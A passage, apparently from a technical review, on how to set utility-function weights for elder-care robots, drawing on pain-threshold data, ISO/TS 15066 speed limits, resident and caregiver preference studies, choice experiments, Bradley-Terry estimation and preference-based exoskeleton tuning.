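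Pain is also an unreliable warning of damage. Ten of the 100 Mainz participants developed small bruises, even though the researchers sought only the first sign of pain. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 bruises, so the risk per press was tiny, but a robot that washes someone every day makes many contacts. A resident on blood-thinning medicine would probably bruise more easily. Someone with a spinal cord injury may feel nothing below the injury, so researchers can't measure a pain threshold there. For these people, the limit has to come from signs of tissue damage. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes earlier work in which researchers struck pig skin to learn which collisions cause injury, but healthy pig skin is a doubtful substitute for an old person's thin skin.

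The direction of the force also matters. The Fraunhofer pressing machine pushed at right angles to the body, but a robot that washes or lifts someone also drags the skin sideways, which can tear fragile skin at forces that would be harmless in a straight push. A limit on total force doesn't distinguish pushing from dragging, so an engineer would have to measure sideways force separately.

ISO/TS 15066 also converts its force limits into limits on speed, and this step causes trouble for people who cannot move out of the way. The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for soft tissue. When the robot hits the body part, the tissue compresses until both are moving at the same speed. At that moment, the energy stored in the tissue is

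½ · m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) · v²

where m_R is the effective mass of the robot, m_H that of the body part, and v the robot's speed before contact. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = (F_max / √k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The specification gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kg. If the robot arm has an effective mass of 6 kg, the tissue pushes back with 4 N per millimetre, and the force limit is the 35 N from the bathing benchmark, the highest safe speed is 0.45 m/s.

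That speed assumes the forearm can recoil. If the forearm rests against a bed rail, it behaves as if m_H were infinite, the term 1/m_H disappears, and the safe speed falls to 0.23 m/s. A robot that still moved at 0.45 m/s would reach a force of 70 N. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification's speed limits do not explicitly cover this case, and they recommend the stricter formula whenever a body part cannot move. A mattress gives way a little, so the safe speed for an arm lying on one is probably between the two.

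The specification also allows at least twice as much force in contacts shorter than half a second, because people tolerate a brief blow better than steady pressure. Doubling the force limit doubles the permitted speed. If the person's arm is trapped and the robot keeps pushing after the blow, the lower limit for steady pressure applies.

Paralysis and being trapped are different problems. A limp arm that hangs free recoils from a blow much as any other arm does, because recoil depends on mass and not on muscle. But a paralysed person cannot pull away once the robot has started to push. The pain thresholds suit a trapped limb fairly well, since the Mainz researchers fixed each body part rigidly in place, as DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes. However, the Fraunhofer volunteers could stop a test the moment it hurt, while a care recipient who can neither speak nor press a button depends on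 the robot to detect the pain.

### From pain to comfort

A force that doesn't hurt may still be unpleasant. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed on 29 points of the body in 40 healthy men and recorded the force at which pain began and the most force they could bear. A care robot should work well below both thresholds, in a range where pain studies apply force but don't record how it feels. If a utility function penalised force only from the pain threshold onwards, a robot that stopped just short of hurting someone would score the same as a gentle one.

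An engineer could fit a washcloth with force sensors and record how hard skilled carers press while they wash residents who have agreed to take part. This would give separate ranges of force that the residents already accept on the face, the forearm and the shin. It would not reveal anyone's pain threshold, but measuring that would mean raising the force on a frail person until it hurts, which would be hard to justify. The resident can rate each part of the wash, and a nurse can check the skin the next day for marks that nobody noticed at the time.

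Once the robot is safe enough, the same residents can compare two settings. In a bathing trial, for example, the robot could wash one arm with a target force of 3 N and the other with 6 N, in random order, and the resident would say which felt better. Such trials need more people than they usually get. If 15 of 20 residents chose the gentler setting, the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer it would run from about 51% to 91%. That would suggest that most residents prefer the gentler setting, but the interval is far too wide to set a weight in the utility function, and the result applies only to those two forces.

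Researchers' intuitions are a poor substitute for such trials. In *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot*, Ivanova, Carboni and colleagues (2020) had 44 healthy adults follow a moving target with one wrist while a machine applied forces to the wrist. The forces came from a program that rigidly guided the wrist along the correct path, another person doing the same task, or a program that imitated a human partner. The researchers expected participants to prefer the human partner. After trying all three, participants ranked the human last and the rigid guidance first, although its lead over the imitation was not statistically clear.

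People tended to prefer smoother, more predictable guidance, so smoothness and predictability may be worth including as terms in a care robot's utility function. However, the task had one correct path, and the rigid program had it built in. A person being dressed may want to move an arm differently, and rigid guidance would then feel like being overruled. Ivanova and colleagues also note that passive guidance can hold back learning in rehabilitation, so the setting people like best may not help them recover.

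### Distance and speed near people

A care robot affects people before it touches them. In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a master's thesis at Delft, Landuyt (2026) compared two programs for steering a wheeled robot past people. Under Nav2, a standard program, the robot kept to its path and reacted late. Under the other program, which used a method called social momentum, it turned aside early, so people could see which side it would pass on.

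Landuyt interviewed 20 people about videos of the two programs: seven care workers, four support staff, three robotics engineers, three managers, a doctor and two user or support representatives. In a busy hallway and a narrow passage, people from hospitals strongly preferred the standard program because it was predictable, and some called the program that gave way erratic. People from elderly care preferred the program that gave way because they saw it as attentive to the residents. They saw the standard program as inattentive because it stopped and waited. In an emergency, both groups overwhelmingly chose the program that gave way because it cleared the space efficiently.

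The hospital result counts against using a smoothness penalty as a proxy for comfort. The hospital group preferred the standard program, even though its typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in the two ordinary scenes was 12 to 14 m/s³, compared with 3 to 4 m/s³ for the other program. A weight on smoothness that suited the care home would therefore have pushed the hospital robot towards behaviour that people there liked less.

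The interviews show that the setting matters, but they don't provide numbers for a utility function. The two programs differ in path, timing and smoothness, so a preference for one of them doesn't show which difference people cared about. Landuyt's guidelines for the next version contradict each other. One table gives the hospital robot a small safety margin around people and the care-home robot a large one, but a later list reverses the two. The table also recommends an average speed above 0.8 m/s in hospitals, which is twice the top speed of the program that gives way.

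A better test would change one quantity at a time. The robot could approach a resident at 0.3 m/s and stop when the resident raises a hand, then repeat the approach at 0.6 m/s and, separately, from the side. Residents should take part themselves, since at most two of Landuyt's 20 participants represented the people the robot would pass.

### Missed medicines and refusals

For a medication reminder, an engineer needs two separate figures. The first is the harm of a missed dose, which depends on the drug and the patient and has to come from clinicians. The second, which is missing from Ramanayake and Nallur's simulation, is how much each of the robot's possible responses changes the chance that the person takes the medicine.

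Both figures affect the decision. Suppose a missed dose lowers utility by 10 points and a resident has ignored one reminder. The resident takes the pill 40% of the time after a second reminder and 50% of the time after a visit from the nurse. Calling the nurse is then worth (0.5 − 0.4) × 10 = 1 point more than reminding again, and the robot should call only if the loss of privacy lowers the resident's utility by less than that. If the resident took the pill 90% of the time after a nurse's visit, the call would be worth 5 points. A designer who knows only that insulin matters more than a painkiller cannot tell these two cases apart.

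To measure the second figure, engineers can vary the response at random among people who have agreed to it, and log the doses they take. This is reasonable with a low-risk medicine, but nobody could justify withholding the call with insulin. Engineers would then have to use records of what staff already do, and accept that staff may call sooner for the residents they worry about most.

Refusals should be logged separately, with a record of what the robot offered, how many times it asked, how the person refused, and what the person thought about it a day later. The next-day answer distinguishes a resident who meant to skip a pill from one who had forgotten what it was for. One therapist in the study described next said that staff always try to motivate a resident at least twice, then judge from the person's manner whether to continue. Researchers could use the log to measure how often a second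 request works and how often it only annoys the resident.

### Which value comes first depends on who answers

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked people in a nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. They recruited 23 people: eight caregivers, five therapists, five residents, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, participants first described what mattered to them in each of the robot's six tasks, then picked the three most important values for each from 14 cards. Two focus groups, one for staff and one for residents, lasted 90 minutes each.

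Every group agreed that the robot should accept a resident's refusal to go to therapy, which places autonomy above care. But every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade the person first. Two relatives thought the robot should show some authority, while residents associated respect with having their decisions accepted.

The order changed when safety was at stake. Some residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone after therapy, for reasons such as not wanting to tell the robot where to go. Caregivers worried about falls, and one said that "in this case, safety comes first". Because this view came from caregivers, the study doesn't show that residents themselves rank safety above autonomy. Zhong and Schmiedel advise designers to look for a solution that preserves both, such as a way for the resident to walk alone within reach of help.

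How often people mention a value is a poor guide to what they would give up for it. In the same study, participants mentioned competence most often, and autonomy was well down the list. An engineer who turned these counts into weights would give autonomy a small weight, even though every group put it above care when the two conflicted.

Zhong and Schmiedel review earlier studies in which the answers also depended on who was asked. In one, caregivers and medical staff judged a case in which a camera monitors the bathroom for falls and the older person asks it to stop filming. Medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted to respect the request at once, whereas caregivers considered the observation part of their duty. In a second case, where the person does not take medicine despite the robot's reminders, the two groups reached similar decisions. In another study, experts from the care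 and robot industries ranked the social values of care robots, placing technological innovation and benefits to labour and health near the top and autonomy lower down. All these samples are small or specialised, so the rankings are better evidence of which conflicts a robot will face than of how to weight the competing values.

### How dependence changes preferences

People who need a lot of help may want different things from a robot than people who can only imagine needing it. Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*, surveyed 385 people aged 65 to 99 in Hong Kong. They used a standard index of six basic activities, such as bathing and dressing, to classify 197 participants as independent, 98 as partially dependent and 90 as dependent. Participants rated 48 household tasks from 1 (only a human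 should help) to 5 (only a robot should help), with 3 meaning no preference.

| Task | Independent | Partially dependent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathing | 1.86 | 3.37 | 3.56 |
| Walking | 2.98 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Brushing teeth | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.08 |
| Getting dressed | 2.51 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Eating | 2.48 | 2.33 | 2.38 |

Independent people clearly wanted a human to bathe them, while both groups who needed help leaned towards a robot. The level of dependence accounted for about half of the variation in answers about bathing. It made no significant difference for eating, where every group preferred a human. Overall, respondents leaned towards a robot for reminders to take medicine (3.54) but strongly preferred a human to decide which medicine to take (2.11).

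This is good evidence that engineers should not substitute the views of healthy older people for those of care recipients. It is weaker evidence of why the groups differ, because Lee and colleagues questioned each person only once and so could not tell whether people change their minds as they come to need help. The survey also excluded anyone diagnosed with cognitive impairment, and its interviewers found participants in public places, so the dependent group included only people who could still go out. Finally, a rating of 3.56 for bathing reflects who people think should wash them, but not how hard or how fast a robot should do it.

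### Could choice experiments supply the trade-offs?

Interviews show what people care about but not how much of one thing they would give up for another. Health economists measure such trade-offs with discrete-choice experiments. Each participant sees several pairs of options, described by the same few features at different levels, and picks the option they prefer from each pair. *Middle-aged and older people's preference for medical-elderly care integrated institutions in China* reports that health studies typically use four to six features and that 8 to 16 choices per person is ideal.

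The analysis assumes that people choose the option with the higher utility, apart from some random variation. In its simplest form, each option has a score

V = Σ βₖ xₖ

where xₖ is the level of feature k and βₖ is its coefficient. The probability of choosing option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

Software finds the coefficients that best explain everyone's choices. The sum has the same form as a robot's weighted utility function, so the ratio of two coefficients is the exchange rate an engineer is looking for.

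For example, in an invented experiment on medication reminders, the two features are the number of doses missed in a month, with a coefficient of −0.4, and whether the robot tells the nurse about them, with a coefficient of −1.2. The second coefficient is three times the first, so the average participant would accept three more missed doses a month to keep the robot from telling the nurse. A plan with one missed dose and a report to the nurse scores −1.6, a plan with three missed doses and no report scores −1.2, and the formula predicts that 60% of people would choose the second.

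The ratio is safer to use than either coefficient alone. When people answer inconsistently, because they are tired or find the task confusing, all the coefficients shrink together. A group with small coefficients may care just as much as another group but answer less consistently. But an average ratio can hide a split between people who would never accept a report and people who don't mind at all.

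Researchers have already run such experiments on robots and related technology. *The value of social robots supporting informal care* reports one from 2024 with 400 informal caregivers in Hungary and 400 in Poland. They chose between robots that differed in appearance, size, function, remote monitoring, emergency calls and monthly cost, and they placed the most value on robots that help with everyday tasks. In *Preferences for Assistive Healthcare Technology by Older Chinese Adults*, 235 people aged 60 and over faced similar choices, and security was among the features that mattered most to them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applied the method to preferences among ethical principles for AI systems.

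None of these experiments provides weights for a robot's decisions. The Hungarian and Polish carers chose which robot they would pay for, and remote monitoring was a feature that a robot either had or lacked. A care robot has to decide whether to use its camera when a resident has asked for privacy but may have fallen. An experiment could describe that situation to residents, with the care setting as one of the features because of what Landuyt found, and let them choose between two robot responses. It should also let them reject both. The Chinese study of care institutions left out that option so that everyone would choose, but a resident who answers "neither" is refusing what the robot would do, and a forced choice would record that refusal as a preference.

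Quality-of-life scales for social care are another possible source. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, developed in England, describes a person's situation in eight areas, including control over daily life, personal safety and dignity. Its developers asked the public which situations they considered best and worst and calculated weights from the answers. Control and safety can therefore be compared on the same scale, which few other instruments allow, though privacy is not one of the eight areas.

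These weights apply to how a person's life is going, not to single actions. To use them, a robot would have to predict how much one call to the nurse lowers a resident's sense of control. Thirty calls in a month might move the resident down a whole level, but the first call probably does not account for a thirtieth of that drop. The weights also reflect the views of the public, most of whom do not receive care, and the Hong Kong survey suggests that such people may answer differently from people who do. The weights are more useful for measuring outcomes. Residents could fill in the questionnaire before and after some months with a robot, and a fall in the score for control would be a sign that the robot's own weights are wrong. The survey in Hungary and Poland collected quality-of-life scores for carers and health scores for care recipients, but the researchers used them only to adjust for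 differences between respondents.

### Imagined robots and experienced ones

Most of these preferences concern robots that the participants had never used. Lee and colleagues told people to imagine a robot that does household tasks as well as a human. The caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) used a written description and a short video to judge a robot that lifts patients into bed. In a French experiment, *Home over institution?*, participants had to imagine both the care and the severe physical or cognitive impairment that would make it necessary.

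People who already receive care know what that is like, but they still have to imagine receiving it from a robot. Sørensen, Johannesen and colleagues (2024), in *Care-receivers with physical disabilities' perceptions on having humanoid assistive robots as assistants*, held four focus groups in Norway with 18 people aged 18 to 77, most of whom had spinal cord injuries. They showed three films of a humanoid robot doing tasks such as cooking and putting away groceries. One participant imagined holding on to the robot's arm while it gently lifted them into a chair, and thought that would be nice. The films showed no lifting, and AIREC's lifts of a 15 kg mannequin suggest that real transfers may still be far from what the participant imagined.

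It is still useful to know that someone wants to be lifted gently, and a person who depends on others for every transfer is well placed to say so. But people cannot tell from imagining a robot how much speed they would give up for gentleness. Someone may say that speed doesn't matter as long as the robot is gentle, and feel otherwise after hanging in the air for two minutes. The practical course is to use interviews and choice experiments to select the utility function's terms and set provisional weights, then repeat the same choices after people have spent some weeks with the robot. If the answers differ, the later ones deserve more trust, though they too may reflect novelty or politeness towards the researchers.

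### Consent and proxy answers

Researchers often leave out the people engineers know least about. Lee and colleagues excluded older adults with cognitive impairment. Sørensen and colleagues excluded people with severe cognitive difficulties or aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, because their method required conversation. They held a fifth focus group but discarded its data, partly because one of its two members had aphasia. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* lists an earlier robot study with 25 older adults and 17 care partners but only two older adults with dementia.

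Consent is one reason for these gaps. The Fraunhofer volunteers could weigh the risk of a bruise beforehand, and in the pressing tests they held a switch that released the load at once. A person with dementia may be unable to weigh the risk but can often show that they want the contact to stop, by turning away, pushing the cloth aside or crying out. Where the law allows a relative or guardian to consent on someone's behalf, researchers should still treat such behaviour as a reason to stop. They should also record it, because it is direct evidence about comfort from a person who cannot fill in a questionnaire.

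People who agree to be measured may still object to some recipients of the data. In a Japanese survey of attitudes to home-care robots, about 80% of users were willing to share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with healthcare professionals for research, but only 40 to 50% were comfortable sharing them with robotics companies, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use*. A manufacturer that collects the data itself may therefore get a smaller and more trusting sample than a hospital would. The figures also suggest that a privacy term in the utility function needs to depend on who receives the data, since a single weight for "data shared" would treat a nurse and a company alike.

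When a resident cannot answer a question, researchers often ask a relative or caregiver as a proxy. They have to decide whether to ask what the resident would say or what the proxy thinks is best, because the answers can differ. A caregiver might know that a resident hates having the nurse told and still believe that the robot should tell the nurse. The resident's dislike belongs in the resident's autonomy term, but the caregiver's belief is a judgement about how to weigh autonomy against health. If that judgement enters the same term, the robot will treat it as the resident's wish. The choice of proxy also matters, as caregivers and medical staff disagreed about the bathroom-camera case.

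Researchers can check proxies against residents who can answer for themselves. If carers rate the discomfort of a wash at 3 out of 10 on average and the residents rate it at 5, the carers underestimate it by 2 points. Adding 2 points to the carers' ratings for everyone else would require these pairs to be a random sample, like the paired trials that correct a simulator's bias. They cannot be, because the residents who can answer are the ones without severe dementia. Carers may misjudge a silent resident by more than 2 points, or in the other direction. Comparing their ratings with flinching, turning away and marks on the skin would give at least some independent evidence for the residents who cannot speak.

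## Setting the weights on the physical robot

After a resident has compared washes, or a carer has rated them on the resident's behalf, an engineer has to turn the answers into weights. The simulated weights are the obvious first guess, because they at least produced a working robot. But they mostly reflect a designer's assumptions, so a modest number of answers from the resident should be enough to override them.

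### From comparisons to weights

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which applies the formula from choice experiments to washes the person has felt. The chance that the person prefers option A to option B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

When two options have equal utility, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either. The chance of choosing the option with higher utility rises to 73% when the difference is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Under this model, people can contradict themselves, but they do so less often when the options are far apart in utility.

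Suppose a care recipient compares a slow wash with a fast one 20 times and prefers the slow one in 15. The estimated probability is 0.75, so

U_slow − U_fast = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The Wilson interval, a standard approximation for proportions, gives a 95% confidence range of 53% to 89% for the probability. The utility difference could therefore be between about 0.1 and 2.1. Twenty answers are enough to show which wash is preferred, but they give little idea of how strongly. If the slow wash also delays breakfast, and the delay lowers utility by 0.8 on the same scale, the robot should wash slowly if the difference is 1.1 and quickly if it is 0.1. Narrowing the range to 0.25 on either side of the estimate would take about 330 comparisons.

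The first guess from the simulator can make up for some of the missing answers. Suppose the simulated weights favour the fast wash, and the engineer would expect a resident with those weights to choose it 62% of the time. That corresponds to a difference of −0.5. The engineer also has to state how far off this guess might be, as a standard deviation. A common approximation then averages the guess d₀ and the estimate from the answers d₁, each weighted by its precision:

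d = (d₀/s₀² + d₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

The answers give d₁ = 1.1 with s₁ = 0.52. If s₀ is 1, the result is about 0.76, so the robot switches to the slow wash. If s₀ is 0.25, the result is −0.2, so the robot keeps washing fast even though the person chose the slow wash three times out of four. An engineer who has no data to support a simulated weight should therefore give it a large s₀.

A first guess also keeps the estimate finite when a person always gives the same answer. Without one, if a person chose the slow wash 20 times out of 20, the estimated difference would be infinite, although we could conclude only that it is probably above 1.6.

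The 1.1 applies to two whole washes, which may differ in force as well as speed. To separate the effects of force and speed, the engineer has to vary them independently and fit U = Σ wᵢfᵢ to all the answers together. The fᵢ for each wash should be the values measured during it, not the simulator's predictions. Otherwise, the simulator's error will distort the new weight, as it did the weights in the earlier examples.

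Some people will say that they have no preference. In one exoskeleton study described below, the program ignored such answers, and in another it counted each as one vote for both sides. If five of these answers are added to the 15 and 5, ignoring them leaves the estimate at 1.1, while counting them gives 20 to 10, or an estimate of ln 2, about 0.7. The second rule seems better, because indifference is evidence that the difference is small.

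### What pooling gains and hides

Suppose five residents answer 20 questions each and choose the slow wash 75 times in total. The estimate is still 1.1, but its 95% range shrinks to between 0.65 and 1.55, half as wide as before. The engineer gets this gain only if the residents have similar preferences. The same total could come from four residents choosing the slow wash 18 times each and the fifth choosing it three times. The true differences would then be near 2.2 for the four and −1.7 for the fifth. A pooled weight would understate how strongly the four prefer the slow wash and give the fifth resident the wrong wash every day.

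This happened in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). For each of six exoskeleton users, the researchers fitted a cost function to data from the other five and used it to predict that person's preferences between gaits. The predictions were right 62.5% to 100% of the time for five users and 12.5% of the time for the sixth, far worse than guessing. A different measure, which favoured keeping the body's weight over the supporting foot, predicted all of the sixth user's preferences. The percentages are rough because each person made only a few comparisons, but the sixth user seems to have wanted nearly the opposite of what the others wanted.

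A compromise is to assume that each person's utility difference is near a group average, and to estimate both the average and the spread. Suppose the average is 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new resident chooses the slow wash once in five comparisons. Those answers alone would give an estimate of −1.4. Combining them with the group average and spread, using the formula above, gives about zero, so the robot has no clear reason to prefer either wash. After four slow choices in 20, the estimate is −0.8. This method keeps the robot from misjudging most new residents based on a few answers, but people with unusual tastes have to answer more questions before the robot follows their preferences.

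### Choosing the next question

Each comparison takes a resident time and effort, so the robot should ask the questions whose answers will change the weights most. These may not be the questions whose answers are hardest to predict. If two washes are almost identical, the resident's choice between them is almost random, and the engineer learns nothing from it about how much the resident values speed.

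A better measure subtracts the randomness that would remain even if the weights were known:

information = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the chance of choosing A under one plausible set of weights, the averages run over all plausible sets, and H is entropy, which measures unpredictability and equals 1 bit for a fair coin. Suppose the slow wash is equally likely to be better or worse by 2 for the resident. A resident for whom it is better would choose it 88% of the time, and one for whom it is worse would choose it 12% of the time. Before the resident answers, the two choices are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Knowing which type the resident is would reduce it to 0.53 bits, so the answer gives about 0.47 bits of information about the weights. If the two washes are identical, both entropies are 1 bit and the answer gives no information.

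The form of the question matters as well. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, tested a method that chooses which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request. It groups similar situations and asks more often in groups where people's answers have contradicted the robot's predictions. It then picks a form of feedback by weighing how much the robot has learned from each form, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond, with a bonus for forms the robot has rarely used.

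The researchers ran the physical test with a Kinova Gen3, a seven-joint arm. The arm had to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box to separate bins without hitting objects on the table, some of which were fragile. Thirty adults aged 18 to 72 taught it by approving single moves, correcting them, ranking two moves or guiding the arm by hand. Each participant trained the robot under four conditions in varied order.

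| How the robot chose its questions | Collision penalty | Workload (1–7) | Perceived competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive situations and form | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Random situations, adaptive form | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive situations, guiding by hand only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Earlier information-based method | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |

Choosing the situations and the form together clearly beat fixing either one. The advantage over the earlier method is less certain, because the gap of 1.17 is about one standard error of the adaptive result and Anand and colleagues report no significance test for the penalties. Participants rated the adaptive robot significantly more competent than the second and third versions, but not significantly more competent than the earlier method. Workload did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and any other condition.

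The experiment taught the robot a rule that was the same for everybody. The researchers decided in advance which collisions were mild and which were severe, and assumed that people answer accurately. They also fixed the weight of the collision penalty relative to the task. A care robot that has to learn how much one resident minds being washed fast has no correct answer set in advance. The method's stopping rule could still be useful in care. The robot stops asking once its predictions match the feedback closely enough, and in simulation this reduced the number of questions with little loss of performance.

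### Exoskeletons tuned by preference

The exoskeletons described earlier adjusted themselves to reduce the wearer's energy use, and their score did not include comfort. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) instead asked wearers which of two gaits they preferred. Their exoskeleton, Atalante, moves the legs with 12 motorised joints. Energy use was a poor measure of what its users liked, because they did not have to put effort into walking.

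Three able-bodied people tried step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. After each trial, they compared it with the previous one and could ask for longer or shorter steps. To choose the next trial, the program drew a utility function at random from those that fitted the answers so far and tried the step length with the highest utility under that function. At first the drawn functions varied widely, so the program tried a wide range of step lengths. As the answers reduced the uncertainty, it settled on a narrow range. After 20 trials, each person ranked three step lengths without knowing how the program had scored them, and all three rankings matched the program's.

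The 2020 study extended the method to six settings, including step width and pelvis tilt. Ten values for each would give a million combinations, so the program searched along one random line at a time, always through the best gait found so far. After 30 trials, six able-bodied users compared their tuned gait with four random ones. They preferred the tuned gait in 20 of 24 comparisons. Four users chose it every time, one chose it three times, and one chose it only once, so the tuning apparently failed for that last user.

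Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 comparisons. Bayesian optimisation is a search method for settings that are expensive to test. A statistical model predicts the utility m(x) of each untried setting x and the uncertainty s(x) of that prediction, and the program tries the setting with the highest value of

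m(x) + κ s(x)

The larger κ is, the more the program favours settings it has little data on over those that already look good. Liu and colleagues reduced κ slightly after each comparison. They also drew most new candidates from the region the wearer had liked so far, which made the search faster.

Five able-bodied people in their twenties took part, and tuning and checking took about 21 minutes per session. They chose the tuned setting over a random one in 90.7% of the checks. This is an easy test to pass, and when participants chose the random setting, it tended to resemble the tuned one. A stricter test would compare the tuned setting with the one the engineer would otherwise have used, such as the best from the simulator. In follow-up tests with two or three of the participants, the tuned settings cut energy use by about 15% compared with unassisted walking, though the program had not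 optimised for energy use.

Twenty minutes is short enough for a care home. But everyone in these studies was able-bodied and could tell two gaits apart, remember the first while trying the second, and stop the machine. Someone with dementia may be unable to do any of these things. The engineer would then have to rely on observed reactions and assign each one a higher noise level. The 2019 method already allows higher noise levels for doubtful answers, so they change the weights less than clear ones do.

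### Mixing simulated and physical trials

All the comparisons in these studies took place on the exoskeletons themselves. An engineer with a usable simulator can save some physical trials by treating the physical score as the simulated score plus an error:

y_robot(x) = y_sim(x) + e(x)

The program runs many simulations to learn y_sim and a few physical trials to learn e. Suppose a washing robot has three speed settings, which score 6 (slow), 8 (medium) and 7 (fast) in simulation. The engineer tries medium on the robot first, and it scores 5, so the error e at that setting is −3.

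The next speed to try depends on how strongly the errors at different speeds are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the expected error at the other two speeds is 0.8 × −3 = −2.4. The corrected scores are then 3.6 for slow and 4.6 for fast, and medium is still the best. If the correlation is 0.2, the corrected scores are 5.4 and 6.4, and fast looks better than medium. In the first case the engineer concludes that the simulator overestimates the score at every speed, and in the second that something is wrong with the medium setting. One physical trial cannot show which conclusion is right, so the program has to estimate the correlation from several trials.

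The program can also choose at each step between a simulation and a physical trial, by comparing how much each would reduce its uncertainty relative to the resources it uses. If a simulation takes a minute of computing and a physical trial takes half an hour of a resident's time, the program chooses simulations at first. Simulations soon stop helping because they cannot reduce the uncertainty about the simulator's error, as with the corrected success rates earlier.

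It makes sense to use simulated and physical runs together for the fᵢ that a simulator can compute, such as the force and duration of a wash, and to use people's answers for the wᵢ.

#### Keeping the search within safe bounds

A search that favours uncertain settings is dangerous when a setting can hurt somebody. Liu and colleagues limited their search to ranges they had already judged safe. This is simple, but a range for each setting does not directly limit what happens to the person, and the engineer has to know the safe ranges in advance.

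A more flexible version models the dangerous quantity separately and tries a setting only if

m_F(x) + κ s_F(x) ≤ F_max

where m_F is the predicted peak force, s_F its uncertainty and F_max the limit. Suppose the limit is 35 N, κ is 2, and the robot has only washed with a target force of 3 N. At a target of 4 N the program predicts a peak of 16 N with an uncertainty of 4 N, and 16 + 8 = 24, so it may try it. At 6 N it predicts 24 N with an uncertainty of 7 N. That gives 38, so the setting is off limits for now. If trials at 4 and 5 N go as predicted, the uncertainty at 6 N might fall to 3 N, which brings the bound to 30 N and allows a trial. The robot therefore approaches firmer settings in small steps, starting from one known to be safe.

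The protection is statistical. With κ = 2 and normally distributed errors, a setting right at the bound would exceed the limit about 2.3% of the time. Over 20 such trials, the chance of at least one breach is 37%. Raising κ to 3 lowers that chance to about 3% but slows the search. The calculation also assumes that force changes smoothly with the setting, which isn't true when a cloth snags on a hospital wristband. The robot still needs a hard limit on measured force, regardless of the predicted force.

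### Policies that accept new weights

A planner can use a new weight immediately, but an ordinary policy is trained for one set of weights. If every comparison required training a new policy, a resident might wait hours or days between washes.

Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), in *AMOR*, avoid this by making the weights an input to the policy. AMOR's policy controls characters that imitate recorded human movements, and its reward has seven terms, such as keeping the joints at the right angles and moving smoothly. At the start of each training episode, the program draws seven random weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. The policy receives them along with the state of the robot and earns the reward they define. A second network predicts the future total of each term separately, and the program applies the weights afterwards. This works because the expected return is itself a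 weighted sum:

J(π, w) = Σ wᵢ Jᵢ(π)

where Jᵢ(π) is the expected total for term i. After training, an engineer can change the weights and see the robot's behaviour change at once.

Training took about five days on one graphics card. The researchers then ran the policy on a two-legged robot with 20 joints. With equal weights, its legs jittered much more than in simulation, and a higher weight on smoothness reduced the jitter. For a double pirouette, they needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up enough spin, and a higher weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these weights took about a day on the robot. Ten attempts would have taken about seven weeks if each had required retraining.

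This flexibility has two drawbacks. AMOR's policy learned more slowly than one trained with a single fixed set of weights, and it had not quite caught up when training ended. The engineer also cannot add a term after training. A washing policy trained only on speed and smoothness would have no force weight for the engineer to adjust if a resident complained that the robot pressed too hard.

Here the smoothness weight corrected for the hardware. An engineer tuning such a policy for a resident should first adjust the weights for the hardware, using a dummy. The engineer should then use the resident's answers to adjust the weights only within a range already tested, because every combination of weights is in effect a different policy.

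Within a tested range, though, this kind of policy suits comparisons well. The robot could wash each forearm at a different setting, ask the person which felt better, update the weights and offer a new pair of settings the same morning.

### Does following preferences improve assistance?

*Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) tested a more basic assumption, that people notice when a robot follows their preferences and like it better. Two robot arms helped 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 39 with three tasks: bringing an empty spoon to the mouth, fitting a shoe and putting on a sleeved garment. Before each task, participants chose how fast the robot should move, how much it should talk and one setting specific to the task, such as how close the spoon should come. Each action that went against these choices reduced the planner's reward, but the planner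 could still choose it.

Each participant experienced every task twice. In two of the three tasks, one run followed the person's choices and the other used different settings. In the third, both runs used the same settings, which the person had not chosen. Participants then said which run had used their preferences, or that they were not sure. They were right 72% of the time, counting "not sure" as correct when neither run had used their choices. Guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time.

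The result for pleasantness is weaker than it looks. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences. The average was 4.02 for tasks where one run used them and 3.27 for tasks where neither run did. But when neither run used their preferences, the statement didn't apply, and some participants gave a middling score for that reason. The wording also encouraged agreement from people who knew the purpose of the study. Separate ratings after each run would have been a fairer test. For feeding, the most intimate of the three tasks, the paper reports no significant difference.

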